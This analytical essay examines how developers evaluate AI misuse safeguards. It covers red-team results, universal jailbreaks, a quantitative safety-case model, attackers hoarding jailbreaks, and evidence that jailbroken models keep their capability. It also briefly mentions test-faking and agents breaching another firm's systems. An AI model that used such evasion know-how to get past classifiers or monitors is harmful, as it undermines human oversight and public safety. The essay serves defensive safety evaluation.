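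OpenAI's threat model was somewhat broader than Anthropic's because it covered novices and also experts working with known biological threats. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected an attacker to need persistent access over weeks or months, and it made universal jailbreaks its main concern.

### The layers and their measured gaps

OpenAI reported separate results for three layers of protection. On hard prompts written by red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model's training led it to respond safely 87.9% of the time. A fast classifier then checked whether a conversation concerned biology. It caught 96% of the biology content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. It passed what it caught to a slower reasoning model, which checked whether the content was dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content.

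Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives about 2.4%, which is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous requests that get through because the layers can fail together and OpenAI tested them on different material. The monitor's test set also included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of it, so its 83.8% score understates how well it would do on ordinary misuse.

The monitor's recall also came with false alarms. About 35% of the difficult examples it flagged did not belong in the dangerous categories. OpenAI accepted this and said it preferred to block some safe uses.

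FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking the whole system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some layers of safeguards but not all. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

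### What the red teams found

Sixteen specialists from OpenAI's network of testers made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had refused too readily. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports the 16 as a share of 110 attack attempts, but the system card counts them out of all 179. Before launch, OpenAI either patched each of the 16 or decided on review that the content was allowed. It did not publish how many fell into each group, so the exercise exposed at most 16 gaps in the safeguards.

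The UK AI Security Institute found more serious problems, identifying seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. The work began on o3 with older safeguards, and the attacks later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI gave the institute help that an ordinary attacker would lack, including prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance and the safety monitors' written reasoning. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe individual parts of the system. An outsider without this help might have found fewer attacks.

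OpenAI patched all seven. At the time of the system card, it still planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing.

OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help from the agent with its safeguards in place. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took quizzes about two biological agents, with and without access to ChatGPT agent. With access, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell slightly, from 37.8% to 36.9%, on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. The study could have missed a smaller benefit, and an hour-long quiz is a weak test of what someone could achieve over weeks of trying.

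Finally, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process flagged all the active testers for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but testers who attack a model all day are presumably easier to spot than someone who spreads a few careful questions over a month.

### What counted as sufficient

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
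| Capability | Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 | OpenAI assumed "High" without definitive evidence |
| Sufficiency test | Significant obstacles on the likeliest paths to harm | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently minimized" |
| Published numbers | An expectation of how often public jailbreaks would be available | A minimum recall of 95% for the topic classifier |
| Powers of decision and review | The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews the safeguards and orders corrections | An advisory group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision |
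| Withheld | Detailed threat models, arrangements with outside hosts, sensitive technical information | The full Safeguards Report, the risk threshold for submissions, details useful to attackers |

Both companies relied on judgement to make their release decisions. OpenAI's framework comes closer to a numerical test, because it calls for staff to choose a measure and a threshold for each safeguard. Possible measures include how long it takes to patch a jailbreak and how many accounts a red teamer can open undetected. The ChatGPT agent system card gives neither figure. It reports that 16 submissions crossed a risk threshold but not what the threshold was, so a reader can't tell whether it was demanding.

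OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must say so publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a defensible way to think about uplift, since blocking help that is freely available elsewhere achieves little. It also means that safeguards too weak for release one year might be enough the next.

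OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse leadership's decision. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reconsiders the safeguards before each new model and must investigate and act within 30 days of learning about a change that could materially weaken the case. Neither company's published rules let outside testers block a release. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the time of the Opus 4 launch, noted that such policies were voluntary in the United States.

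Both companies had good reasons for secrecy, because a full account of the weak points would help attackers. But readers then have to trust the companies' judgement on the points that matter most. In *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI's standard for protecting the model from theft was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that the company had met it. Theft matters here because a stolen model would be as unprotected as an open-weight one.

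### Found, fixed, therefore ready

OpenAI's system card lists seven attacks and seven patches. The patches show that OpenAI closed seven holes, but they are weak evidence of how many are left. VentureBeat described the red-team findings as giving OpenAI's engineers what they needed to write and deploy fixes before launch, and said of the outcome that "the results speak for themselves". But a long list of fixes could come from thorough testers who had found nearly every hole, or from a system with so many holes that any competent team would find seven.

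The number of attacks the UK institute found in each round would help to tell these situations apart, but OpenAI published only the total. If the institute had found four in its first round, then two, then one, then none, that would suggest that few were left to find, at least for that team and its methods. If it had found about two in every round, it would probably have found more in a fifth.

The other is the overlap between teams. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two teams independently find *a* and *b* holes, with *m* in common, the total is roughly *ab*/*m*. Suppose each team finds seven. If six are the same, the estimate is about eight holes, and the teams have found eight. If only one is the same, the estimate is 49, and the teams have found 13. In both cases the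 developer could truthfully say it had fixed everything the testers reported.

Even that estimate would probably be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy holes, but it would still be useful. OpenAI had at least three groups attacking related versions of its system and did not report how much their findings overlapped.

The breadth of each fix also matters. Blocking one wording of an attack still lets similar wordings through, but training a classifier to recognise a whole family of attacks may block methods that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic has the better evidence on this point. It split about 16,000 recorded red-team prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

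Repairs can therefore generalise, but the later attacks were recorded before the new classifier existed, so nobody had designed them to beat it. A real attacker would see that the old method had stopped working and try another. The repair also made the classifier stricter, raising false positives on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

### The developers' reply

Neither company claimed to have found every weakness in its safeguards. OpenAI said that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after launch. It considered the risk sufficiently minimised because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, because it might ban users who looked for them, and because it expected to learn of public ones and fix them quickly. Anthropic made nearly the same argument. If this argument is right, the number of remaining weaknesses matters less than how quickly each one is fixed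 after someone finds it.

Anthropic roughly estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. Under its threat model, this could still be a large improvement, because a novice who needs help for months would keep losing access to it.

The share of the year during which a public jailbreak works is roughly the number of such jailbreaks per year, multiplied by the days each one lasts, divided by 365. If each lasted five days, about 7 to 15 a year would fall within Anthropic's range. The company said it could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, but that deployment might take days. It expected repairs would often take one to ten days in total. An attack that exposed a basic weakness could take weeks or months to fix, and a single jailbreak that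 worked for six weeks would exceed the lower end of the range.

This estimate is more useful than a count of fixes because later experience can prove it wrong. But Anthropic did not set it as a limit. It said it would very likely notice and consider costly remedies if jailbreaks were available "far more frequently", but did not say how frequent that would be. The policy had called for evidence, specified in advance, that would show the system to be within the accepted range of risk. The estimate only partly meets that requirement because no trigger for action is attached to it.

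Fast repair also depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak. Public jailbreaks are easy to notice because the developer can search for them like anyone else. For private ones, Anthropic argued that an attacker would have to find a method well before all the bounty hunters, red teamers and people who post jailbreaks online, which it thought unlikely. To encourage reports, it raised its bounty to as much as $26,000, or up to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. The bounty gives people who want money or recognition a reason to report, but not an attacker who wants the weapon. Neither company published the share of successful private jailbreaks that its monitoring would catch.

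The case for layered defence is stronger when the layers fail for different reasons. A clever prompt that gets past a classifier does not automatically stop the account from being banned for suspicious behaviour. FAR.AI's warning about a single point of failure shows why developers have to test whether their layers fail for different reasons instead of just counting them.

### The tests in late 2026

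OpenAI kept the approach it had used for ChatGPT agent in its next major release, which the *GPT-5 System Card* treated as "High" in biology on similar grounds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the higher "Critical" threshold, for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a "Critical" model needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release.

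In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI planned to revise the framework after its own agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under Californian and European law.

OpenAI also began to ask for safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Those guidelines concern models that misbehave during training, not customers who misuse them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases as part of a process that runs from research to public release, with one review before staff can use a model and another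 before the public can.

A safety case would make it easier to see which evidence supports which claim, and to notice that a list of patched attacks does not support a claim about future attacks. It would not settle how much evidence is enough, so somebody at OpenAI would still have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may get a better view of that judgement. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, are starting to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

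According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained in August 2026 that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed. Its aim of making jailbreaks of Fable 5 slow and costly was close to the test it had applied to Opus 4, and both relied on judgement instead of a pass mark. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, so its judgement could also lead it to delay a release.

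## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case

Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed test results for their 2025 releases, but neither published a calculation of expected harm based on those results. The UK AI Security Institute worked on filling this gap. In February 2025, it proposed five principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. In May, it and researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT published a complete argument, with equations, for releasing a hypothetical model.

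### The five principles

The institute's plan, set out in AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. The developer turns a rule such as "no cyberattacks" into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model, and names the attackers and assumptions it has in mind.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers off the system altogether, and some keep the others working over time.
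3. Gather and document evidence, such as red teaming, tests on fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The UK AI Security Institute also sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version.

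The last step is the hardest because a developer could complete the first four and still not know whether five hours of expert effort per jailbreak is a lot or a little. When it introduced the example safety case, the UK AI Security Institute asked what developers should measure and what threshold they should set for a given level of risk.

### Safety cases before AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes, requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and to cover one specific use in one setting. A safety case for a chatbot behind classifiers therefore does not cover the same model when vetted biologists use it without the classifiers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report separately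 on each major way they offer a model.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A regulator sets goals, and the operator has to argue that its plant meets them instead of following a fixed list of rules. Railways, airlines, hospitals and carmakers later adopted this approach.

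*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for advanced AI, and the institute's example later extended safety cases to misuse safeguards.

### The imaginary developer

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose AI assistant would meaningfully help with some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer hosts the assistant itself, uses refusal training and classifiers, checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and classifiers on the jailbreaks it has learned about.

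The attacker works alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.

The developer sets a limit on the expected harm the assistant may add, measured in deaths or financial losses per year. Companies' policies usually describe risk levels in words, so the developer first has to convert one of those levels into a number. The safety case then has to show that the expected harm added by the assistant, with its safeguards, stays below the limit.

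### From red-team hours to the cost of evasion

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of causing harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They do not show it to the people building the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the classifiers to those requests.

A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Testers can reword requests, split them into pieces, start with the easiest ones, and use any jailbreak a novice could find online or buy. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent getting past the safeguards.

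Account bans would leave testers little time to look for jailbreaks, so in the main test they keep their accounts and learn when they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the testers' totals for each ban. For example, if a tester spends ten hours fulfilling a request and would have been banned twice, and each new account takes 15 hours to get, the request counts as 40 hours. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers cannot try.

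Daily retraining needs a similar correction because a tester who finds a good jailbreak could run through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, while a novice on a long project could use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the tested range.

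GovAI finds that most current evaluations cover the model's own safeguards but not access controls or monitoring after release. The separate test of bans is a practical way to include at least one of these.

### From the cost of evasion to expected harm

The uplift model estimates how much harm novices would cause without the assistant and how much they would cause with it. Expected harm in either situation is

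*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who has spent time *t* succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant. (The published formula for the second term contains the success curve for the assistant without safeguards. This is apparently a misprint, since the definitions call for the curve without AI.)

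Safeguards affect the result by costing attackers time. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes a total time *E*(*r*), which comes from the red team. Then

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here "pre" means the assistant before the developer adds safeguards, and "post" means the assistant afterwards. A novice who has had *r* answers has the same chance of success in both cases, but getting *r* answers takes longer with safeguards, and some novices will give up first.

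### A worked run

The published text specifies only a few inputs, such as the two-week minimum and the three useful requests a day. The other values here are invented to show how the model behaves and do not indicate the real level of risk.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, of which six last one month, three last three months and one lasts six months. Each success causes $10 billion of damage. With an unguarded assistant, the chance of success after *t* months is 0.1% × *t*², which gives 0.1% after one month and 3.6% after six. Without any assistant, the same progress takes four times as long. The developer will accept at most $100 million a year of added expected damage.

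If the red team finds that getting each request past the safeguards takes four hours, three requests add 12 hours, or one and a half working days, to the one day the novice would have spent with an unguarded assistant. The project then takes 2.5 times as long. If evasion takes only two hours per request, the project takes 1.75 times as long.

| Situation | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
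|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.004 | $43 million | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.069 | $690 million | $647 million |
| Safeguards, four hours per request | 0.011 | $110 million | $67 million |
| Safeguards, two hours per request | 0.023 | $225 million | $182 million |

The developer can release the assistant if evading its safeguards takes four hours per request, but not if it takes two. Halving the evasion time multiplies the added harm by 2.7, because faster progress helps most in long attempts, which are the most likely to succeed. At eight hours, the added harm falls to zero because the assistant would be no faster than working without it, and a sensible novice would stop using it.

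A universal jailbreak changes the result much more. Suppose a novice spends half a month finding one that then works on every request permanently. Half a month of full-time work is roughly three times the 27 hours that testers needed on average to find each universal jailbreak of Anthropic's last-generation classifiers. Yet the assistant would still add about $462 million a year, over two thirds of the figure with no safeguards. Safeguards that take effort to evade on every request protect far better than safeguards an attacker has to beat only once. This is a strong reason to patch jailbreaks quickly, because each patch forces the attacker to start searching again.

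### After release

The developer follows three policies for acting on these estimates. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team working throughout the deployment, giving it months to search and the same access to forums and black markets that an attacker has. If the evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the limit, the developer must fix the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

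Clymer and colleagues argue that risk would rise gradually after a jailbreak, since novices still need time to finish their projects. They simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards never recover. With their example settings, risk took three months to reach the limit, so a developer that acted within one month would have time to spare. If risk instead jumped at once to the unguarded level for one month of the year, the yearly total in the worked run would rise from $67 million to about $116 million, which is over the limit.

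That margin depends on the kind of harm. The authors accept that a one-month response is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave this as an open problem. Some cyberattacks probably belong in this group. The example therefore fits slow biological or chemical projects best.

### The argument as premises

Clymer and colleagues arrange the safety case as a tree of nested claims. In a plainer form it runs as follows:

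1. The assistant can push risk over the limit only by helping novices along the route to harm that the developer has studied.
2. Red teamers get past the safeguards at least as quickly as real novices would, on similar requests, and the model behaves the same way in the test as in use.
3. The developer has not overestimated how much time an account ban costs an attacker.
4. Given these evasion costs, the uplift model does not understate the harm.
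5. Even if the safeguards stopped working today, risk would stay below the limit for at least another month.
6. The developer will notice rising risk and correct the deployment within a month.
7. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is available.

Therefore, the assistant does not add more expected harm than the limit allows.

The argument depends on all seven premises. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be about 48%. The assistant might still be safe if one premise were false, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

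The first premise is that no other route to harm matters. But an assistant that can help with one kind of weapon may help with others, and the developer's only evidence for the premise is the opinion of experts who have looked at the capability tests. For a domain with many routes, the paper suggests testing harms that are unusually easy to get help with, assuming that people who can't get help with those can't get help with the rest. The developer would need separate evidence for that assumption.

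### Red teamers and real attackers

The test in the example favours the attackers. The developer hires testers with a record of beating safeguards, pays them large sums for success and drops those who do badly. The testers own no shares in the company, so they don't profit from a release. They know as much about the safeguards as an attacker could learn, and the grader tells them how good each answer is. Their results probably overstate the danger posed by a lone novice.

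But after release, a novice can also copy published jailbreaks. The average tester may be much better than the average novice but still worse than the best jailbreak writers. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues have the red team search the internet for other people's methods. The estimate made before release will also tend to be the most optimistic one, because there are no published jailbreaks to copy yet.

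Another weakness is that the model counts an attacker's hours, and adding up hours has the limits already seen in the bug bounties. The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. An automated attack like the one by Davies and colleagues uses little human time but a lot of computing, which someone with $30,000 could buy. A developer using the example today would need curves for money as well as time.

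The developer also has to show that the model does not behave better in tests than in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to show this again for every new model.

### Can anyone know the harm inputs?

Red teaming supplies only one input, *E*(*r*). Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage from each success, how long novices persist and how their chances of success grow with time. Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, so there is little data for checking these estimates. The authors call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

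Controlled studies can, in principle, help estimate the chances of success. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing studies of harmful uplift, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticised them for inadequate samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safe stand-in tasks, and performance on these may not predict performance on the real task.

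Vaccaro and colleagues recommend studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety, and recommend testing directly whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. The trial of a jailbroken Opus 4, with eight people in each group, would not have met that standard.

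The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. The uplift model assumes that it stays the same whether or not the assistant exists, but people may be more willing to attempt harm if they have a capable assistant. If the assistant raised the number of attempts in the worked example from 10 to 15, the added harm at four hours per request would be about $122 million instead of $67 million, and the developer could not release the assistant.

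*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a project on cyberattacks, has met the same objection. It multiplies the frequency of attacks by their chance of success and the harm each one does. A commenter doubted that this was better than asking experts to estimate the total damage directly. He pointed out that attacks might become more frequent once they were very profitable, and that defenders would spend more on protection as their losses grew. Estimating each factor separately misses such effects unless someone adds them.

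Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". A developer can always assume more attempts or more damage. But if it does this for every input, the estimate may be so high that no useful assistant could pass, and Clymer and colleagues warn against evaluations that "cry wolf".

The model is more trustworthy for comparisons than for estimates of total risk. In the worked run, halving the evasion time multiplies the added harm by 2.7, regardless of the number of attempts and the damage per success. Those are the two least certain inputs, and both cancel out of the ratio. The ratio still depends on the success curves and on how long people persist. A developer could use such ratios to choose between a stricter classifier and a faster patching team, but not to show that the total risk is acceptable.

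### Jailbreaks that stay secret

The premise that the developer will notice rising risk and correct it within a month holds only for jailbreaks the developer learns about. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans for fast repair had the same weakness.

Some attackers have a reason to wait before using a jailbreak at all. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models the choice. Using a jailbreak exposes it to discovery, but holding it back means that it may stop working before the attacker gets anything from it. Suppose the chance that it still works halves every *h* months, and its value rises by the same amount each time AI capabilities double, which takes *τ* months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then proportional to

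2<sup>−Δ/*h*</sup> (1 + Δ/*τ*)

and is highest at Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or at zero if that is negative. The post takes *τ* to be about 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do longer tasks. If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker does best to wait about 13 months. If the half-life is under three months, there is no reason to wait.

If this is roughly right, a quiet period after release is weaker evidence than it looks, because attackers may be saving their best jailbreaks for a better model. The same calculation suggests that developers could aim to change their safeguards often enough that even undiscovered jailbreaks tend to fail within three months, which would make hoarding them no longer worthwhile. Known weaknesses are easier to address, but retraining on them daily would do little against a method the developer has never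 seen.

The post focuses on well-funded, strategic groups, while the example safety case is about lone novices. Other people's secrecy partly protects against a novice, who can't use a jailbreak that nobody publishes or sells. The imaginary developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market when their price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. The premise therefore holds up fairly well for novices, but it would fail for an organised group that finds its own jailbreaks and keeps them secret. A developer worried about such groups would need a different safety case.

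### Does a jailbreak weaken the model?

Developers have sometimes been reassured by the idea that a jailbroken model gives worse help. Many jailbreaks disguise a request in a code or a long story, so the model has to work through the disguise as well as answer the question. In a 2025 paper, Nikolić and colleagues called the resulting drop in performance the "jailbreak tax". They tested eight jailbreaks on mathematics and biology questions and found drops ranging from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the jailbreak. The strongest models they tested were a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both far less capable than today's strongest models.

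Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the exercise at Anthropic with newer models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most from bounty participants and expert red teamers and the rest from published research. They applied these to five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, and compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak. An attacker would try different ways of asking a question, so they tested ten prompting strategies for each combination and kept the best score.

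When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with the jailbroken score averaged over all the jailbreaks.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
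| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Hazard-related biology (WMDP Bio) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology (VCT, text only) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning problems, which account for most of its remaining loss. Its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, did without a jailbreak. That comparison matters more to an attacker than the percentage lost, because a slightly weakened new model can still be better than anything available the year before.

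Stronger models do better partly because they can decode disguises that confuse weaker ones. The jailbreaks that added the most text to a request also tended to reduce accuracy the most, but attackers do not have to use those. The automated attack by Davies and colleagues adds text that misleads the classifiers but leaves the question readable, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under this attack at maximum thinking effort. In a separate test, the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifier, depending on the model. Versions that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not weaken the model further.

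Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in their safety cases that a jailbreak will meaningfully reduce a model's capability. A developer that wants to count such a loss should measure it for the specific model, jailbreak and task.

The advice is sound, although the experiment does not entirely rule out the older view. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, all the models were Claude models, and the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary trial, a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by an average of 40%, although one cut it by only 1.7%. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to this setting without much optimisation, and they expect that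 a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the model's ability.

Small losses can compound over a long project. In the earlier example of twenty independent steps, a 7.7% loss at each step would cut the attacker's chance of finishing to about a fifth of what it would be with an unguarded model, while a 2% loss would cut it only to about two thirds. A developer can't choose which jailbreak the attacker will use, so it is safer to plan for the smaller loss.

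The institute's example handles this problem better than Anthropic's argument for Opus 4, which treated the ability a model loses when jailbroken as one of several reasons for reassurance. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that gives the same answers as unrestricted access, and their simulation assumes that an assistant whose safeguards fail is as useful as one that never had any. Any loss of quality affects the result only through the grader's scores for the answers testers obtained. As long as the red team tries the jailbreaks that degrade answers least, the developer is not relying on a weakness that the next model may not have.

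### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

The oldest complaint about safety cases, which applies to every industry that uses them, is that the author starts from the claim that the system is safe and then looks for support. Hawkins attributes the best-known version of this criticism to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who warned of confirmation bias, arguments written after the design is finished, and safety cases that exist only as paperwork.

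The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled his official inquiry's finding that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The document left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He called the result "paper safety" and proposed the name "risk case" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

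Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend the method, reject some of the criticisms but accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Hawkins proposes that writers challenge a safety case as they build it. After each step of the argument, they look for evidence that the claim is false, or for reasons why the evidence might not support it. Independent reviewers then examine the whole safety case, and the writers revise it whenever the system or its use changes.

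The example safety case has some of these protections. The red team is paid for proving the developer wrong, and this work continues after release. If the developer expects risk to exceed the limit and can't repair the safeguards, it has to restrict access. Anthropic's estimate for Opus 4 didn't include a condition for restricting access.

Other parts of the argument rely on expert judgement that nobody in the example is assigned to challenge. In five places, including the inputs to the uplift model, such judgement is the only evidence that Clymer and colleagues list. Following the institute's own principles would help, because they include having outsiders review the evidence and the final justification.

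Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In aviation, a safety case starts with the design and explains how each engineering decision reduced the danger. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and report that it was acceptable in tests. The example does cover the period after release, but it barely addresses earlier choices, such as whether to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Clymer and colleagues mention that option in an appendix and note that nobody yet knows how well it works.

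The worked run shows how confirmation bias could affect even an argument with a numerical limit. At two hours per request, the assistant adds $182 million of expected damage a year and fails. A developer that wants to release it could ask its experts to reconsider their estimate of ten attempts a year. If they lowered it to five, the expected damage would fall to $91 million and the assistant would pass with no improvement in its safeguards. No existing data could prove the new estimate wrong. A developer can guard against this by having outsiders approve the inputs before the red team starts, and by publishing any later change to them with the reason.

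## How quickly jailbreaks appeared after past releases

Many inputs to a safety case are guesses, but developers can use past experience to check their estimates of how long safeguards will last under attack. The UK AI Security Institute has timed its own experts as they tried to break leading models. Security companies, researchers and hobbyists have also publicly announced jailbreaks, often within days of a launch. The timed tests suggest that the best safeguards have become much harder to break, while the public claims suggest that almost every model is jailbroken within a week or two of release. Both can be true because the tests and the claims involve different requests and different standards of success.

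### Hours of expert work

The institute measures how long an expert red teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak. In its comparison of two systems released six months apart, the time rose roughly 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Timing ended when a single attack got the model to comply with a high share of biological-misuse requests it should have refused.

The two times measure somewhat different work, because the expert had to invent an attack only for the newer system. Part of the improvement therefore came from fixing known vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute also cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, since the answers could be inaccurate or a novice might be unable to use them.

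The improvement is probably real, but two measurements leave its size very uncertain. If an expert's chance of succeeding is the same in every minute, two equally strong systems would produce a gap as large as 40-fold in favour of the newer one only about 2% of the time. On the same assumption, the data fit a true difference anywhere from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold.

The institute doesn't name the two systems, which may have come from different developers. The times it reported for recent models also varied widely between companies, so some of the gap may reflect who built each system rather than when.

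The improvement is also mostly limited to biology. On one model, the institute's experts needed hours to jailbreak it for biological requests and minutes for other harmful ones. Developers often build their extra classifiers for a single domain, and a category of requests is easier to block when it has few harmless uses. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk.

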